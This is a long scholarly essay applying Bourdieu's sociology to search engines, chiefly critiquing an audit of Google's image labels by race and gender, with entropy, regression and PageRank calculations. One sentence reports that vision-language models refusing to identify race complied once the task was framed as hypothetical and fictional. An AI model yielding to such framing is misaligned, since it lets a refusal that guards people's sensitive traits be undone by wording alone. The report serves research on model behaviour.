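One objection is that personalized feeds divide the public into small groups, so no algorithm could have power across all fields. The paper responds that studies have found little evidence of such isolation and that audiences are concentrated on a few large platforms. This shows that the platforms have reach, but reach alone does not determine who gains prestige, and the paper acknowledges that its proposal is untested. The sociologist Ori Schwarz makes a related argument that follower counts turn social capital into a resource people can use in many fields, but Airoldi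 (2023), in *Why sociological theory matters in the age of algorithms*, finds it unclear how this resource relates to the other forms of capital. One could ask the same about Google Scholar, where a high position may bring an academic a better job or only more citations.

When researchers compare a search system to a school, the system does the grading and web authors are the pupils. Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya (2021), in *Beyond Algorithmic Bias*, use the same theory but treat the algorithm as the pupil. They collected the labels that Google's reverse image search gave to photographs of people. They argued that the algorithm would repeat the values of its data, its engineers and the company that owns it, as a child repeats what school and family have taught. Researchers who treat the algorithm as a pupil will ask what it learned and from whom, while those who treat it as a school will ask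 whom it grades and whether the people graded accept the results. Search also resembles school only loosely, because children have to attend school and leave with certificates that employers recognize, while web authors receive no such certificate for ranking well.

### Whether a machine can have a habitus

Many readers of Bourdieu would reject the phrase "machine habitus" because habitus belongs to people with bodies and life histories. Treß (2025) acknowledges this in *Tracking Down the Musical Habitus of the Machine* but still uses the term. Anne's ease in front of the class included her posture, voice and timing, and it came from years of family dinners. She also cared about the mark, whereas a ranking program has nothing to win and no belief that the competition is worth joining. Its owners have a great deal to win, but that is a reason to study them, not to attribute a habitus to the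 program.

Researchers outside sociology have raised related doubts about language models. Miroshnychenko and Beknazarov, in *Semi-Participants*, argue that these models produce fluent text without the bodily, tool-using and socially supported practice that meaningful participation requires. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) warns that treating a model as a psychological agent may be a category error. It attributes the cultural patterns in a model's outputs to training and deployment rather than to beliefs or stable ways of seeing the world, and describes that behavior as unstable. If this is right, instability is a problem for attributing habitus to a model, in addition to the lack of a body, because habitus is by definition lasting. A model whose apparent culture changed with the wording or language of the prompt would fit that definition badly.

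Airoldi concedes that machines have no consciousness or meaningful understanding of reality, but argues, in a passage Rödl quotes, that they still contribute in practice to the reproduction of society. In a 2023 interview with Rannisto and Tikka, in *Konehabitus nyt! Bourdieulainen tutkimus algoritmien yhteiskunnassa*, he described machine habitus as "automatic body language without a body." He pointed out that machines translate books without understanding the language and recommend music to experts without knowing its history. They have acquired a practical skill from examples, without explicit rules, which resembles what Bourdieu called a feel for the game. A spam filter and a large language model differ little by this standard, and Airoldi did not think ChatGPT's arrival required changing the concept.

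The reply is convincing about skill. As Airoldi (2023) points out, engineers no longer write all the rules but let the system make and adjust them from data. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, for example, became racist by learning from Twitter users' replies, which nobody at Microsoft had intended. But the reply does not address the stake, so a researcher who wants to know who gains from a ranking must still look for interests among companies, advertisers and website owners.

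The term may also only rename what it should explain. Treß accepts that nobody can study a machine's embodied dispositions, and instead reads its outputs as documents of its habitus. Asked to plan a music lesson "in a regular school," ChatGPT proposed note values, clefs and the circle of fifths, which Treß takes as a sign that it is oriented toward Western classical music. This is a reasonable description, but if the lesson plan is the only evidence for the disposition, the disposition cannot also explain the lesson plan. Researchers would need to use the disposition to predict something else, such as which instruments appear when the same system is asked for a picture of a musician.

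Rama and Airoldi (2025), in *The sociocultural roots of artificial conversations*, come closer to this kind of evidence. They conducted 39 interviews with ChatGPT, Gemini and Replika, asking the chatbots to play people in different jobs, including professors, construction workers and hairdressers, and found regular differences in lifestyle and taste by class. The chatbots had evidently learned associations between occupation and taste. But they were playing assigned roles, which they could do convincingly without having the habitus of the people they portrayed. The study is therefore better evidence of how the models represent class than of any class position of their own.

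Reviewers have also asked whether habitus can explain change. Cavalcante Silva, reviewing *Machine Habitus* in *Tecnoscienza*, observes that habitus in Bourdieu's work often looks like a "print" that hardly changes, and that Airoldi says little about this criticism. Sociologists were arguing about this long before anyone applied habitus to machines. Margaret Archer objected that people deliberate about their lives and do not just act out their upbringing. Carrigan (2015), in *Reframing Margaret Archer's critique of habitus*, suggests that the disagreement is more about how to explain social change than about what goes on in people's minds.

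In the interview, Airoldi said that *Outline of a Theory of Practice* leaves plenty of room for improvisation, whereas *Distinction* seems to allow no escape from class. He agreed that Bourdieu was probably too rigid in treating habitus as fixed early in life, and cited the French sociologist Bernard Lahire, who has shown that people acquire conflicting dispositions in different settings. Treß cites a study in which choirboys moved in and out of conventional ideas of masculinity. These revisions make habitus more realistic but harder to test, because a theory that allows for both stability and change is compatible with any outcome.

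Google's engineers can alter a search ranking in an afternoon, whereas Anne cannot replace her upbringing. Pornography stopped leading the results for "black girls" after one such change. Developers of language models also alter their systems through fine-tuning, which is further training in which people judge a model's answers. In *Autocompleting inequality*, Zajko (2025) argues that fine-tuning uses human judgment to reshape how these systems reproduce inequality, and that commercial imperatives largely drive the process. An account based only on what a system learned from its data would miss these decisions. A researcher can still use the term "machine habitus" for patterns learned from data, if they state in their hypothesis how long the patterns should last and what would alter them.

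### The four claims

The accusation that a search system reproduces inequality combines four claims, whichever role researchers give the algorithm. The system's outputs contain a social hierarchy (*carriage*), the hierarchy comes from identifiable makers and data (*origin*), users take it as neutral (*recognition*), and it helps inequality persist (*reproduction*). The table applies these claims to the example of "professional." Professional occupations in US labor statistics include nurses, teachers and engineers, many of whom never wear a suit to work. A results page full of suits might therefore present the dress of lawyers and bankers as that of professionals in general.

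| Claim | Observable sign | Rival explanation | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carriage | The results show suits far more often than people in professional jobs wear them, and viewers associate suits with high status | The researcher's wording, location or choice of test material produced the pattern | The pattern disappears with other wordings, locations or material |
| Origin | Changing a particular dataset, rating guideline or ranking goal changes the share of suits | The design of the model produces the pattern whatever the data, or the pattern is so common on the web that no particular maker accounts for it | The share of suits stays the same after researchers replace the suspected data or rule |
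| Recognition | Users describe the pictures as simply what professionals look like, and rely on them when choosing clothes or judging others | Users notice the slant but find the results convenient | Users point out the slant without prompting and allow for it in their choices |
| Reproduction | Over time, gaps in hiring or pay are wider among comparable groups that use the results than among those that do not | Family wealth, schools and employers keep the gaps open regardless | The gaps are equally wide with and without the results, or the results narrow them |

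Rival explanations for carriage matter because a study that doesn't look for them might report effects of its own methods as cultural values. Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya found that labels about children were most common for Asian and Indian people, while labels about old age were most common for white people. They attributed this to the ages of the people in their test photographs rather than to Google. They also found the German word for "hairstyle" among the most frequent labels for Black people, and recognized that this was because they had connected to the internet from a German address.

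Suppose carriage holds and "professional" returns suits under every reasonable wording. The origin claim concerns the people and materials behind the results, which the results alone do not reveal. The page could look the same whether raters preferred formal pictures or photographers tagged little else as "professional." *The Algorithmic Unconscious* (2026) argues for another possibility in language models, that the architecture generates biases of its own, for example through the way a model weights the words in a passage. This differs from the view of the philosopher Luca Possati, who thinks that developers project their own unconscious conflicts and blind spots onto the systems they build. Researchers could test the architectural explanation by training the same architecture on different data. If the bias changed with the data, the architecture could not be the whole explanation.

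Recognition depends on the users, and two people may respond differently to the same page. One may conclude that professionals wear suits, while another sees the suits as a stock photography cliché. A survey asking whether search engines are biased would not show how users respond to a page. Airoldi remarked in his interview that we know these systems express social inequality but still treat them as neutral technical objects. *Digital habitus* similarly argues that the effect of AI depends partly on a shared worldview that leads people to believe in it. How users act on search results is therefore better evidence than their general statements about bias.

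Reproduction requires still more, because users might believe the pictures and do nothing differently, or might turn up in suits and get no more job offers than before. Kay and colleagues found in an experiment that a page of results shifted people's estimates of women's share of a job, but they did not follow anyone into the labor market. Inequality can also persist without the other claims being true. In his 2023 article, Airoldi reports Schwarz's argument that algorithmic power can work without people consenting to it or even being aware of it. For example, a bank's software can block a card payment whatever the customer thinks of the software. Airoldi answers that talk of objectivity helps legitimize such systems. If Schwarz is right about a given search system, it may preserve inequality without the acceptance that Bourdieu's account requires.

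### The charge of circularity

A theory can't be tested if any result would count as confirming it, and applications of Bourdieu to algorithms can be criticized for this. Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya found that Google was more likely to apply the label "beautiful" to Black people than to white people, and the same was true of "ugly." They took both results as evidence of a focus on the looks of non-white people. They also found that the label "human" went mostly to images of people other than white men, which they read as a sign that the algorithm treated white men's humanity as a given. If the label had gone mostly to white men, a critic could also have called that bias, saying that the algorithm treated them as the standard human beings.

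The reading of "beautiful" and "ugly" is defensible. Commenting on a woman's looks at a business meeting makes her appearance the issue whether the comment is polite or rude, so a hierarchy might well affect how often labels mention appearance rather than whether they flatter. But this is a prediction about frequency, and researchers should state it before seeing the labels so that the results can refute it. In this study, it would have had mixed success. Asian people were less likely than white people to receive the labels "cute" and "hot," which does not fit a general rule that the system applies appearance labels more often to non-white people.

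Airoldi's scheme of possible outcomes has a similar problem. As Rödl summarizes it, an algorithm can reinforce or transform existing distinctions, either for individual users or for a whole platform. These four combinations cover almost anything an algorithm might do to a culture. Airoldi calls them static approximations of a process that never stops, and they are useful for sorting cases. They become a hypothesis only when a researcher says which outcome to expect and why. For example, a researcher might predict that autocomplete will reinforce majority views because it draws on what most people type. Suggestions would then move toward the majority's wording even in regions where local usage differs.

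The table helps because researchers must state, for each claim, what evidence would support it, what rival explanation could account for that evidence, and what finding would count against the claim. They also can't use evidence for one claim to defend another that has failed. For example, if users do not take the results at face value, the recognition claim fails even if the results do contain a hierarchy.

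Some circularity remains because researchers still have to decide which culture is dominant and which labels express it, and a coder who knows that a picture shows a Black woman may interpret its label accordingly. Researchers can write the coding rules in advance and hide the pictures from the coders, but the rules will still rest on a judgment about society. The claim about recognition is also easy to protect from evidence. When users criticize the results, a determined theorist can reply that they remain deceived at some deeper level, much as Bourdieu treated the success of working-class pupils as support for a system that mostly excluded them. Researchers can prevent this only by deciding beforehand how much criticism would count as seeing through the results. Evidence about reproduction might take decades to appear, and until then the claim should be reported as untested.

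The claims in the table also don't test the theory as a whole. If all four failed for one search engine, Bourdieu might still be right about schools. Researchers can reasonably judge the theory by whether it leads them to look for things they would otherwise have missed, such as the class meaning of a suit, and whether they find them.

### Applying a class theory to gender and race

Rama and Airoldi observe that researchers on AI bias have studied gender and race extensively but class much less. Applying Bourdieu could have filled this gap, but Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya, like many others who study bias in search, used his theory to interpret differences by gender and race. They concluded that Google's labels reproduced a "white patriarchal society." It is not obvious that a theory of class and schooling can support this conclusion.

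The main difficulty is that brothers and sisters grow up in the same family. Anne owed her advantage over Marc to her parents. If she had a brother, he would have grown up with the same books and dinner conversation, so inherited cultural capital could not explain why he might later earn more than she did. In many countries, girls also get better marks than boys, yet women earn less than men. Families may treat sons and daughters differently, but that is another mechanism and needs its own evidence.

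The mechanism partly fits race, because segregation and unequal wealth affect what families can pass on, but it leaves out discrimination against people who have the right cultural capital. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent about 5,000 fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with names common among white Americans received 50 percent more callbacks than résumés with equivalent qualifications and names common among Black Americans.

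In *Masculine Domination* (1998), a book about gender, Bourdieu returned to his fieldwork in Kabylia and described a society that classed nearly everything as male or female, through oppositions such as high and low, outside and inside, dry and wet, and public and private. Children learned these oppositions through posture, work and the layout of the house, and both sexes came to see them as natural. He considered the relation between men and women the clearest case of symbolic violence, because women judge themselves and others by categories that favor men. As one example from modern France, he noted that most women said they wanted a husband older and taller than themselves.

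This account is more useful for research on search than the theory of schooling because it does not depend on unequal inheritance between families. It suggests that search results should show the same differences between women and men across unrelated topics. Searches about sport, work and science would all present men as active, public and intelligent, and women as decorative or domestic. Evidence that each topic had its own pattern, matching who actually does the activity, would count against the account. The account also suggests that women would accept such results about as readily as men. The second study by Metaxa and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this, since viewers' gender and race affected how they responded to pictures of a job.

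Feminist scholars also doubted that women share the outlook that subordinates them. The French anthropologist Nicole-Claude Mathieu had argued in *Quand céder n'est pas consentir* (1985) that giving in is not the same as consenting, because women who are exhausted, dependent or afraid may comply with a social order they do not accept. She later became a sharp critic of Bourdieu's book. The British theorist Lois McNay valued Bourdieu's approach to the body but thought he exaggerated the stability of gender and underestimated the conflicts people experience as they move between fields, such as work and home. In *Formations of Class and Gender* (1997), Beverley Skeggs followed 83 white working-class women in northwest England. The women knew how others looked down on them. They resented it but still worked hard to appear respectable.

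These criticisms apply to the recognition claim. Someone who keeps using a search engine whose results demean her may have no good alternative, and a job seeker may buy the suit while thinking the convention absurd. Continued use and conformity are therefore weak evidence of misrecognition. Researchers would have to find out whether people regard the hierarchy as right or natural, or have merely adapted to it.

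Intersectional theory treats race, gender and class as systems that work together, instead of starting with class and adding the others. In *Black Feminist Thought* (1990), the American sociologist Patricia Hill Collins described "controlling images" such as the sexually aggressive Jezebel, a stereotype specific to Black women that helps make their exploitation seem justified. Noble's reading of the results for "black girls" draws on this tradition more than on Bourdieu. The history of a specific stereotype explains that page better than cultural capital does. Bourdieu's theory is more useful when a result seems to reward people for mastering a culture, as when the word "professional" brings up a suit, or for explaining why people disadvantaged by a classification accept it.

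The two approaches can also predict different results. If disadvantages of race and gender simply add up, the labels that Black women receive should follow from the separate effects of being Black and of being a woman. If Collins is right, the system should apply some labels to Black women far more often than those two effects together would produce. Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya's main statistical model could not detect this because it included race, gender and age as separate factors, with no term for their combination. They also compared the diversity of labels for each combination of race and gender, but that measure does not show which labels a group receives.

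## Measuring the values in image labels

Carriage is the only one of the four claims that researchers can test from outputs alone. Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya (preprint 2021; journal version in *Social Science Computer Review*, August 2023) tried to test it with Google's reverse image search, which took a picture as its query and returned a short label, related links and similar pictures. They submitted 48,200 pictures of people and checked the labels for a hierarchy of race and gender. They also submitted pictures of technology executives and held Google's owners and designers responsible for the results, but their evidence for carriage comes mainly from the larger test.

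Google no longer offers the product in that form. It launched the product in 2011 as Search by Image (Kellett, 2026, *Celebrating 25 years of visual search innovation*). Lens, Google's visual search tool, came to desktop image search in 2022 (Search Engine Roundtable, 2022, *Finally*). Users could still reach the old results at that time through a "Find image source" button (Li, *Google Images on the web now uses Google Lens*). Since 2025 Lens has also worked with AI Mode, which answers in writing. Google's Gemini model examines the picture and the user's question, retrieves matches through Lens and combines them into one response (McHugh-Johnson, 2026, *Ask a Techspert*).

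The findings therefore describe a past system, though parts of its method may still be in use. *From authority to similarity* (Pearce, Borie and colleagues, 2026) traces Google's move from ranking pictures by the text around them to comparing the pictures themselves, and notes that web text can still help to classify an image. Someone repeating the test on newer models might also get refusals instead of labels. In *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* (2024), GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 at first refused to identify anyone's race, but GPT-4o and one version of Gemini complied once the researchers called the task hypothetical and fictional.

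### The pictures and their labels

Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya used 24,100 pictures from UTKFace, a public collection of faces gathered from the web, with tags for age, gender and race. They submitted each picture to Google twice, once as the original photograph, which might show the person's body and surroundings, and once as a close-up of the face. A program uploaded the pictures through an anonymous browser with a German internet address and saved the label Google returned.

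Google produced 17,944 distinct labels, or more than one for every three pictures. They included "old lady on beach," "happy african with laptop" and "Italian actors over 50." Celebrity names appeared in 13.6 percent of labels, racial or ethnic terms in 6.9 percent, ages in 4.3 percent and locations in 2.1 percent. Nouns appeared in 45 percent, adjectives in 15 percent and verbs in 5.5 percent. A label could fall into several of these categories.

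Between 70 and 90 percent of labels were in English, depending on the racial group. Chinese accounted for 10 percent of labels on faces tagged Asian, Hindi for 6 percent on faces tagged Indian, and Spanish for 6 percent on those tagged "other." Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya concluded that the algorithm viewed language as part of a person's culture. A simpler explanation is that similar pictures tend to appear on pages in those languages.

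The most common labels differed by gender. Women of all ages typically received "girl," while men received "man" and "gentleman." Black men often received "player," and white and Asian men "businessperson," but no occupation appeared among women's top labels. Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya presented these labels in a network diagram, with thicker lines for labels given to a larger share of a group's pictures. The diagram shows the contrast clearly but does not adjust for age, and many of the people in the pictures were children. A fairer comparison would compare how often women over 30 received "girl" with how often men over 30 received "boy."

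About 15 percent of labels indicated a gender, so the researchers could compare them with UTKFace's tags.

| Race tag | Women whose label agreed | Men whose label agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 97% | 88% |
| Black | 97% | 93% |
| Indian | 98% | 92% |
| White | 98% | 98% |

Google's labels disagreed with the UTKFace tag for 12 percent of Asian men and 2 percent of white men. But the tags may be wrong, because nobody asked the people in the pictures their age, gender or race. According to AICIP, the laboratory that distributes UTKFace, an algorithm called DEX estimated these and a human annotator checked the results.

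Age may also account for part of the gap, since the Asian and Indian people in the test photographs were apparently younger, and a baby's gender is harder to see than an adult's. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) reports that the creators of UTKFace also searched the web for words such as "baby" to find more pictures of underrepresented ages. When Google labeled one of those pictures "baby," it may have been returning the search term the creators had used to find it.

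### Why larger groups look more varied

Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya reported that white men received the most varied labels. They measured variety with *entropy*, a quantity from information theory:

H = −Σ P(x) log P(x)

Here P(x) is the share of a group's labels that are x, and Σ adds up the results for all labels. If all the pictures get the same label, its share is 1 and the entropy is 0, because log 1 is 0. If there are four equally common labels, the entropy is log 4, or about 1.39 using natural logarithms. Entropy increases when there are more labels and when their shares are more even.

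The next table lists the reported entropies beside the number of UTKFace pictures for each race, as counted in *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition*. Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya reported no entropy for Asian women.

| Race tag | Pictures | Entropy, men | Entropy, women |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 10,207 | 5.9 | 5.6 |
| Black | 4,555 | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| Indian | 4,027 | 5.27 | 5.27 |
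| Asian | 3,585 | 4.9 | – |
| Other | 1,711 | 5.0 | 4.7 |

If the logarithms are natural, an entropy of 5.9 represents as much variety as 365 equally common labels, and 4.7 as much as 110. But groups with more pictures also tend to have higher entropy. The only exception is that Asian men have slightly lower entropy than "other" men.

This is a problem because small samples make a group's labels look less varied than they are. Suppose every picture in two groups is equally likely to be labeled "man," "actor," "beard" or "smile." The true entropy is 1.39 for both groups. An auditor with one picture from a group sees only one label and calculates an entropy of 0. With two pictures, the labels differ three times out of four, and the estimate averages 0.52. It averages 0.92 with four pictures and about 1.37 with a hundred. An auditor with a hundred pictures of one group and four of the other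 would probably conclude that the first group received richer descriptions, even though Google treated both groups the same.

*Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) shows that the average shortfall is roughly (K − 1)/2N, where K is the number of possible labels and N the number of pictures. The Miller–Madow correction, described in *Entropy estimators for Markovian sequences* (2023), adds this amount back, using the number of labels that appeared in place of K. Both the plain and corrected estimates are unreliable unless pictures far outnumber labels, according to results in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions* (2014). In this study, Google produced nearly 18,000 distinct labels, while the "other" group had about 3,400 pictures, counting both versions of each.

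A better comparison would use samples of equal size. Researchers could draw 700 people at random from each combination of race and gender, calculate the entropy of their labels, and average the results over many draws. All the estimates would still be too low, but by more similar amounts. If white men still scored highest, the finding would be much stronger. Researchers should also repeat the calculation without celebrities. Every famous person's name counts as a separate label, so a group with more celebrities could score higher even if Google's labels for its other members were no more varied.

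The two versions of the study differ on this point. The preprint's abstract attributes "more diverse and positive descriptions of white men" to the algorithm, and a seminar summary from Princeton CITP, a technology policy center, uses the same words. In the journal abstract, Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya kept "more positive" but dropped "more diverse." Neither abstract explains the change. The sample size problem would justify it, but an editor may just have wanted a shorter sentence.

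### From coefficients to pictures

To find out which words went to which groups, Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya chose 39 adjectives describing attractiveness, character, mood, size, status and other features. They then fitted a multinomial logistic regression, a model that estimates the probability of several alternative outcomes. The outcomes here were the 39 adjectives and a residual category for any other label. For each adjective, the model calculates a score:

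score = β₀ + β₁ × age + β₂ × female + β₃ × Black + β₄ × Asian + β₅ × Indian + β₆ × other

"Female" equals 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and the racial terms work in the same way. White men are the comparison group, so their score depends only on β₀ and age. The model estimates the coefficients, written β, from the data. It then turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of an adjective = e^score / (1 + the sum of e^score for all the adjectives)

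The 1 represents the residual category, so e^score gives the odds of an adjective relative to that category. Raising e to the power of a single coefficient gives an *odds ratio*, the factor by which those odds change for that group. The coefficient for women is 2.72 for "beautiful," so the odds ratio is e^2.72, or about 15. For "smart" it is −1.67, so the odds ratio is about 0.19, meaning women's odds of receiving the word were less than a fifth of men's.

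These ratios do not measure how many pictures received either label. For a white woman of 30, the score for "beautiful" is −7.51 − 0.01 × 30 + 2.72 = −5.09. Raising e to that power gives 0.0062. The denominator is only slightly more than 1, so the probability is about 0.6 percent. The same calculation gives 0.04 percent for a white man of 30. For "smart," the woman's score is −5.99 − 0.05 × 30 − 1.67 = −9.16, and her probability is about 0.01 percent. The table shows this calculation for several labels, using the rounded coefficients in the preprint's appendix.

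| Label | Groups compared | Coefficient | Odds ratio | Estimated probability at age 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| beautiful | women with men | 2.72 | 15.2 | white women 0.6%, white men 0.04% |
| smart | women with men | −1.67 | 0.19 | white women 0.01%, white men 0.05% |
| human | women with men | −1.68 | 0.19 | white women 0.3%, white men 1.6% |
| human | Black with white | 1.05 | 2.9 | Black men 4.3%, white men 1.6% |
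| hot | Indian with white | 0.78 | 2.2 | Indian women 2.6%, white women 1.2% |
| poor | Indian with white | 2.69 | 14.7 | Indian men 0.5%, white men 0.03% |

For 10,000 pictures of white women aged 30, the model predicts that about 60 would be labeled "beautiful" and one "smart." For men, it predicts about four labeled "beautiful" and five "smart." Google described almost nobody as smart, so it would be misleading to say that it described men that way. Rare labels are weak evidence about what a typical user sees, but they can still do harm, because a demeaning word may hurt the person who sees it and a popular search engine handles a great many pictures.

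The ratio for "beautiful" also partly reflects English usage, because people often call a good-looking man "handsome." If we add the probabilities of "beautiful," "pretty" and "handsome," a 30-year-old white woman has about a 0.7 percent chance of receiving one of these words, and a white man about 0.2 percent. Google still applied these words to women about three and a half times as often, a much smaller difference than fifteenfold.

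Single words can also be ambiguous without the rest of the label. Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya treated "smart" as a word about character, but in British and Indian English it also means well dressed. Its coefficient for age is −0.05, so a boy of five is about three and a half times as likely to receive the label as a man of 30. Some of these labels may therefore describe neatly dressed children. "Natural" went disproportionately to women and to Black people, perhaps because of phrases such as "natural hair." To check this, readers would need the complete labels and the rule for coding a phrase that contained two of the adjectives, which the preprint does not give.

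The figures for "human" raise doubts about the researchers' view that the algorithm took white men's humanity for granted. If it did, white men should have received the label least often. In the model, white women received it least, and Black women also received it less often than white men (about 0.8 percent against 1.6 percent at age 30). The interpretation therefore fits the differences by race but not those by gender. "Human" might also have been a fallback label for pictures that matched nothing more specific. The group differences would then reflect how well the system matched each group's pictures to more specific labels.

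### Which associations to trust

A statistical test at the 5 percent level gives a false alarm about one time in twenty when there is no real difference. Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya tested 234 coefficients, six for each of 39 adjectives. If race, gender and age had no effect on any of the labels, about 12 coefficients would appear significant by chance. The appendix covers 41 adjectives, which hardly changes this number.

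The appendix marks 63 coefficients as significant, far more than chance would produce. Of these, 49 are significant at the 1 percent level, where chance would be expected to produce only two or three. They include "beautiful" for women, "ugly" for Black people and "poor" for Indian people. The other 14 fall between the 1 and 5 percent levels, where chance alone could produce nine or ten. These include "smart" for women, "bad" for Black and Indian people, and "rich" for Asian people. Several of the claims about character and status therefore rest on the weaker results.

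The number of false alarms may be higher, because the model as described treats the 48,200 pictures as independent even though each face appears twice. UTKFace also took some of its pictures from a celebrity collection, so the same actor may appear many times at different ages. If Google recognized that actor each time, the repeated labels would add little new information. Researchers could account for this by treating all the pictures of one person as a cluster when they calculate the margin of error.

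A few statements in the preprint don't match its appendix. The text describes Black people as less often "kind" and Indian people as less often "good," but neither coefficient is significant in the appendix. The main results table links "sad" to Black and Asian people, while the appendix shows significant coefficients for Black and Indian people. These may be copying errors, but anyone reusing the results should take them from the appendix.

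The model can also miss large differences. The coefficient linking "tribal" to Black people is 6.22, which implies an odds ratio of about 500, yet it is not significant. "Traditional" has similarly large coefficients for Black, Asian and Indian people, and none of those is significant either. This often happens when the comparison group never receives a label, because the model then cannot reliably estimate how much rarer the label is. If no white person in the collection was called "tribal," the model's test would be least useful for the labels that differ most between groups. An exact test, which works directly from the counts, would suit such labels better. These labels are relevant to Bourdieu's theory because calling some people's culture "tribal" or "traditional" clearly treats another group's culture as the standard.

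### What the model leaves out

Some of Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya's strongest conclusions concern non-white women, whom they found Google had sexualized and exoticized. Their model cannot test this because it has no term for the combination of race and gender and instead multiplies the two odds ratios. For "beautiful," being a woman multiplies the odds by 15.2 and being Black by 5.4, which makes the odds for Black women about 82 times those for white men. That figure follows from the model's assumptions, and the true one could be much higher or lower. The researchers could have added the missing terms, as *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (2021), another audit that used UTKFace, did for gender and ethnicity. It reported an odds ratio of 1.186 for the combination of male and white.

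The conclusion about non-white women relies instead on reading the labels. The researchers noticed phrases such as "best african beautiful girls" and "hottest hong kong women," and found no superlatives that mentioned white people. They also reported that most pictures labeled "hot" showed non-white women. That share should be compared with the makeup of the whole collection, where 58 percent of the pictures showed non-white people. If women made up about half of each racial group and ages were similar, the model's coefficients would predict that a little over a third of the pictures labeled "hot" showed non-white women. Either these women received the label more often than the separate effects of race and gender predict, or the researchers exaggerated the pattern when they read the labels. Counting the "hot" labels for each combination of race and gender would show which is true.

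The tags also create a difficulty with age. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) calculated in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* that women in UTKFace are tagged as 5.12 years younger than men on average. The label "cute" became much less likely with age, so a five-year gap would nearly double women's odds of receiving it even if Google treated both genders alike. The regression adjusts for age and found no significant difference between women and men for this word. But the adjustment assumes that the tags are correct and that each extra year reduces the odds by the same proportion, whereas people probably stop using "cute" fairly abruptly after childhood. The entropy figures and the lists of common labels are not adjusted for age.

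The photographs also differ. One person may be in evening dress at a film premiere while another sits in an office or on a village street. If the Indian people in the collection appeared in poorer settings more often than the white people did, Google might have applied "poor" to the settings. This would still be a finding about which pictures circulate on the web, but not about how Google labels similar photographs of different people. The researchers could have investigated this, because they had also submitted close-ups without most of the background. If "poor" disappeared from the close-ups, the setting would be the likely cause. However, the model combines both versions and has no term to distinguish them.

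### How far the labels establish carriage

The evidence is strongest for gender. Google's labels mentioned women's looks more often than men's, even after allowing for age and the word "handsome." The contrast between "girl" and "gentleman" and the absence of occupations from women's most common labels also suggest a gender difference, though both need proper counts. The pattern is less clear for race. Google was more likely to call Black people "ugly" and Indian people "poor," but it was also more likely to call Black men "handsome" and Indian people "beautiful." The results show that race and labels were associated, but it is harder to show that the labels ranked the groups. The claim that white men received richer descriptions is unproven.

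An auditor could have found all of these associations without Bourdieu, but his theory adds a reason to ask what kind of judgment a label makes, as well as whether it is flattering. An audit that scored words as positive or negative would count "beautiful" in women's favor, and "beautiful" and "ugly" might cancel out for Black people. Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya instead asked who was described by looks and who by character or occupation. They could have tested this more directly by combining all the words about looks into one category and all the words about character and work into another, then comparing the balance between the two across groups.

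The theory also led them to claim more than the labels could show. They called the patterns the algorithm's habitus, using Bourdieu's description of habitus as a structure both structured and structuring. By this they meant that the patterns were regular, that the algorithm had learned them from data chosen by its makers, and that the patterns shaped users' behavior. The labels are evidence of regularity, but the study did not examine Google's training data or interview users.

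Finally, the study could not test for differences by class, because UTKFace has no tags for education, occupation or family background. Words such as "classy," "rich" and "poor" hint at class, but they describe how a picture looks rather than the person's actual position. To test for class directly, researchers could photograph the same people in a tailored suit, in overalls and in a supermarket uniform, against the same plain background, and submit all the pictures for labeling. If the suit brought labels about talent and the uniform brought labels about looks or mood, the person's face, age, race or gender could not explain the difference.

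## Cultural capital in ranking and in the use of results

Researchers who study image labels have made little use of cultural capital, the part of Bourdieu's theory that deals most directly with class. The concept applies more readily to web pages and the people who search for them. A ranking system may favor authors who already have credentials and standing, and users may differ in how well they can phrase queries and judge the results.

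### Links as recognition

Larry Page and Sergey Brin designed PageRank, Google's original ranking method, at Stanford University in the 1990s. It scores a page by the links that point to it. A link counts for more if it comes from a page that itself has a high score, and for less if that page also links to many others:

PR(A) = (1 − d)/N + d × (PR(T₁)/C(T₁) + … + PR(Tₙ)/C(Tₙ))

Here A is the page being scored, T₁ to Tₙ are the pages that link to it, C(T) is the number of links going out from page T, and N is the total number of pages. Brin and Page explained d, the damping factor, by imagining a surfer who clicks on links at random but sometimes jumps to any page on the web. With d at 0.85, the surfer follows a link 85 percent of the time. A page's PageRank is the share of time the surfer would spend on it in the long run, so all the scores add up to 1. Lucidar's *PageRank Google iterative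 algorithm* shows that Brin and Page printed 1 − d without dividing it by N, which makes every score N times as large. Because each score depends on the others, a program starts with equal scores and applies the formula repeatedly until the scores stop changing.

Suppose that Anne and Marc are now adults and that each publishes an equally accurate guide to getting a deposit back from a landlord. Their small web has ten pages, and each guide has one incoming link. Anne's comes from a newspaper page with a score of 0.40, where a friend from university works. Marc's comes from a tenants' group whose page scores 0.05. Neither of these pages links to anything else. Every page receives 0.15/10 = 0.015 whatever its links, so the scores are:

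Anne: 0.015 + 0.85 × 0.40 = 0.355

Marc: 0.015 + 0.85 × 0.05 = 0.0575, or about 0.058

Anne's guide scores about six times as high as Marc's. If a newspaper page with the same score had linked to eight guides, each would have received 0.0575, the same amount Marc's guide got from the tenants' group.

In Bourdieu's terms, PageRank counts recognition and weights it by the standing of whoever gives it. The newspaper can make Anne's guide prominent because other sites have already made the newspaper prominent. Bourdieu described literary reputations similarly, with critics and publishers lending authors prestige they had received from others. The damping factor sets how much recognition is passed on. If it were 0, links would have no effect and all ten pages would rank equally. Brin and Page suggested 0.85 and most people have kept it, but Boldi, Santini and Vigna, in *PageRank as a Function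 of the Damping Factor*, called the choice "eminently empirical" and noted that nobody had justified it analytically.

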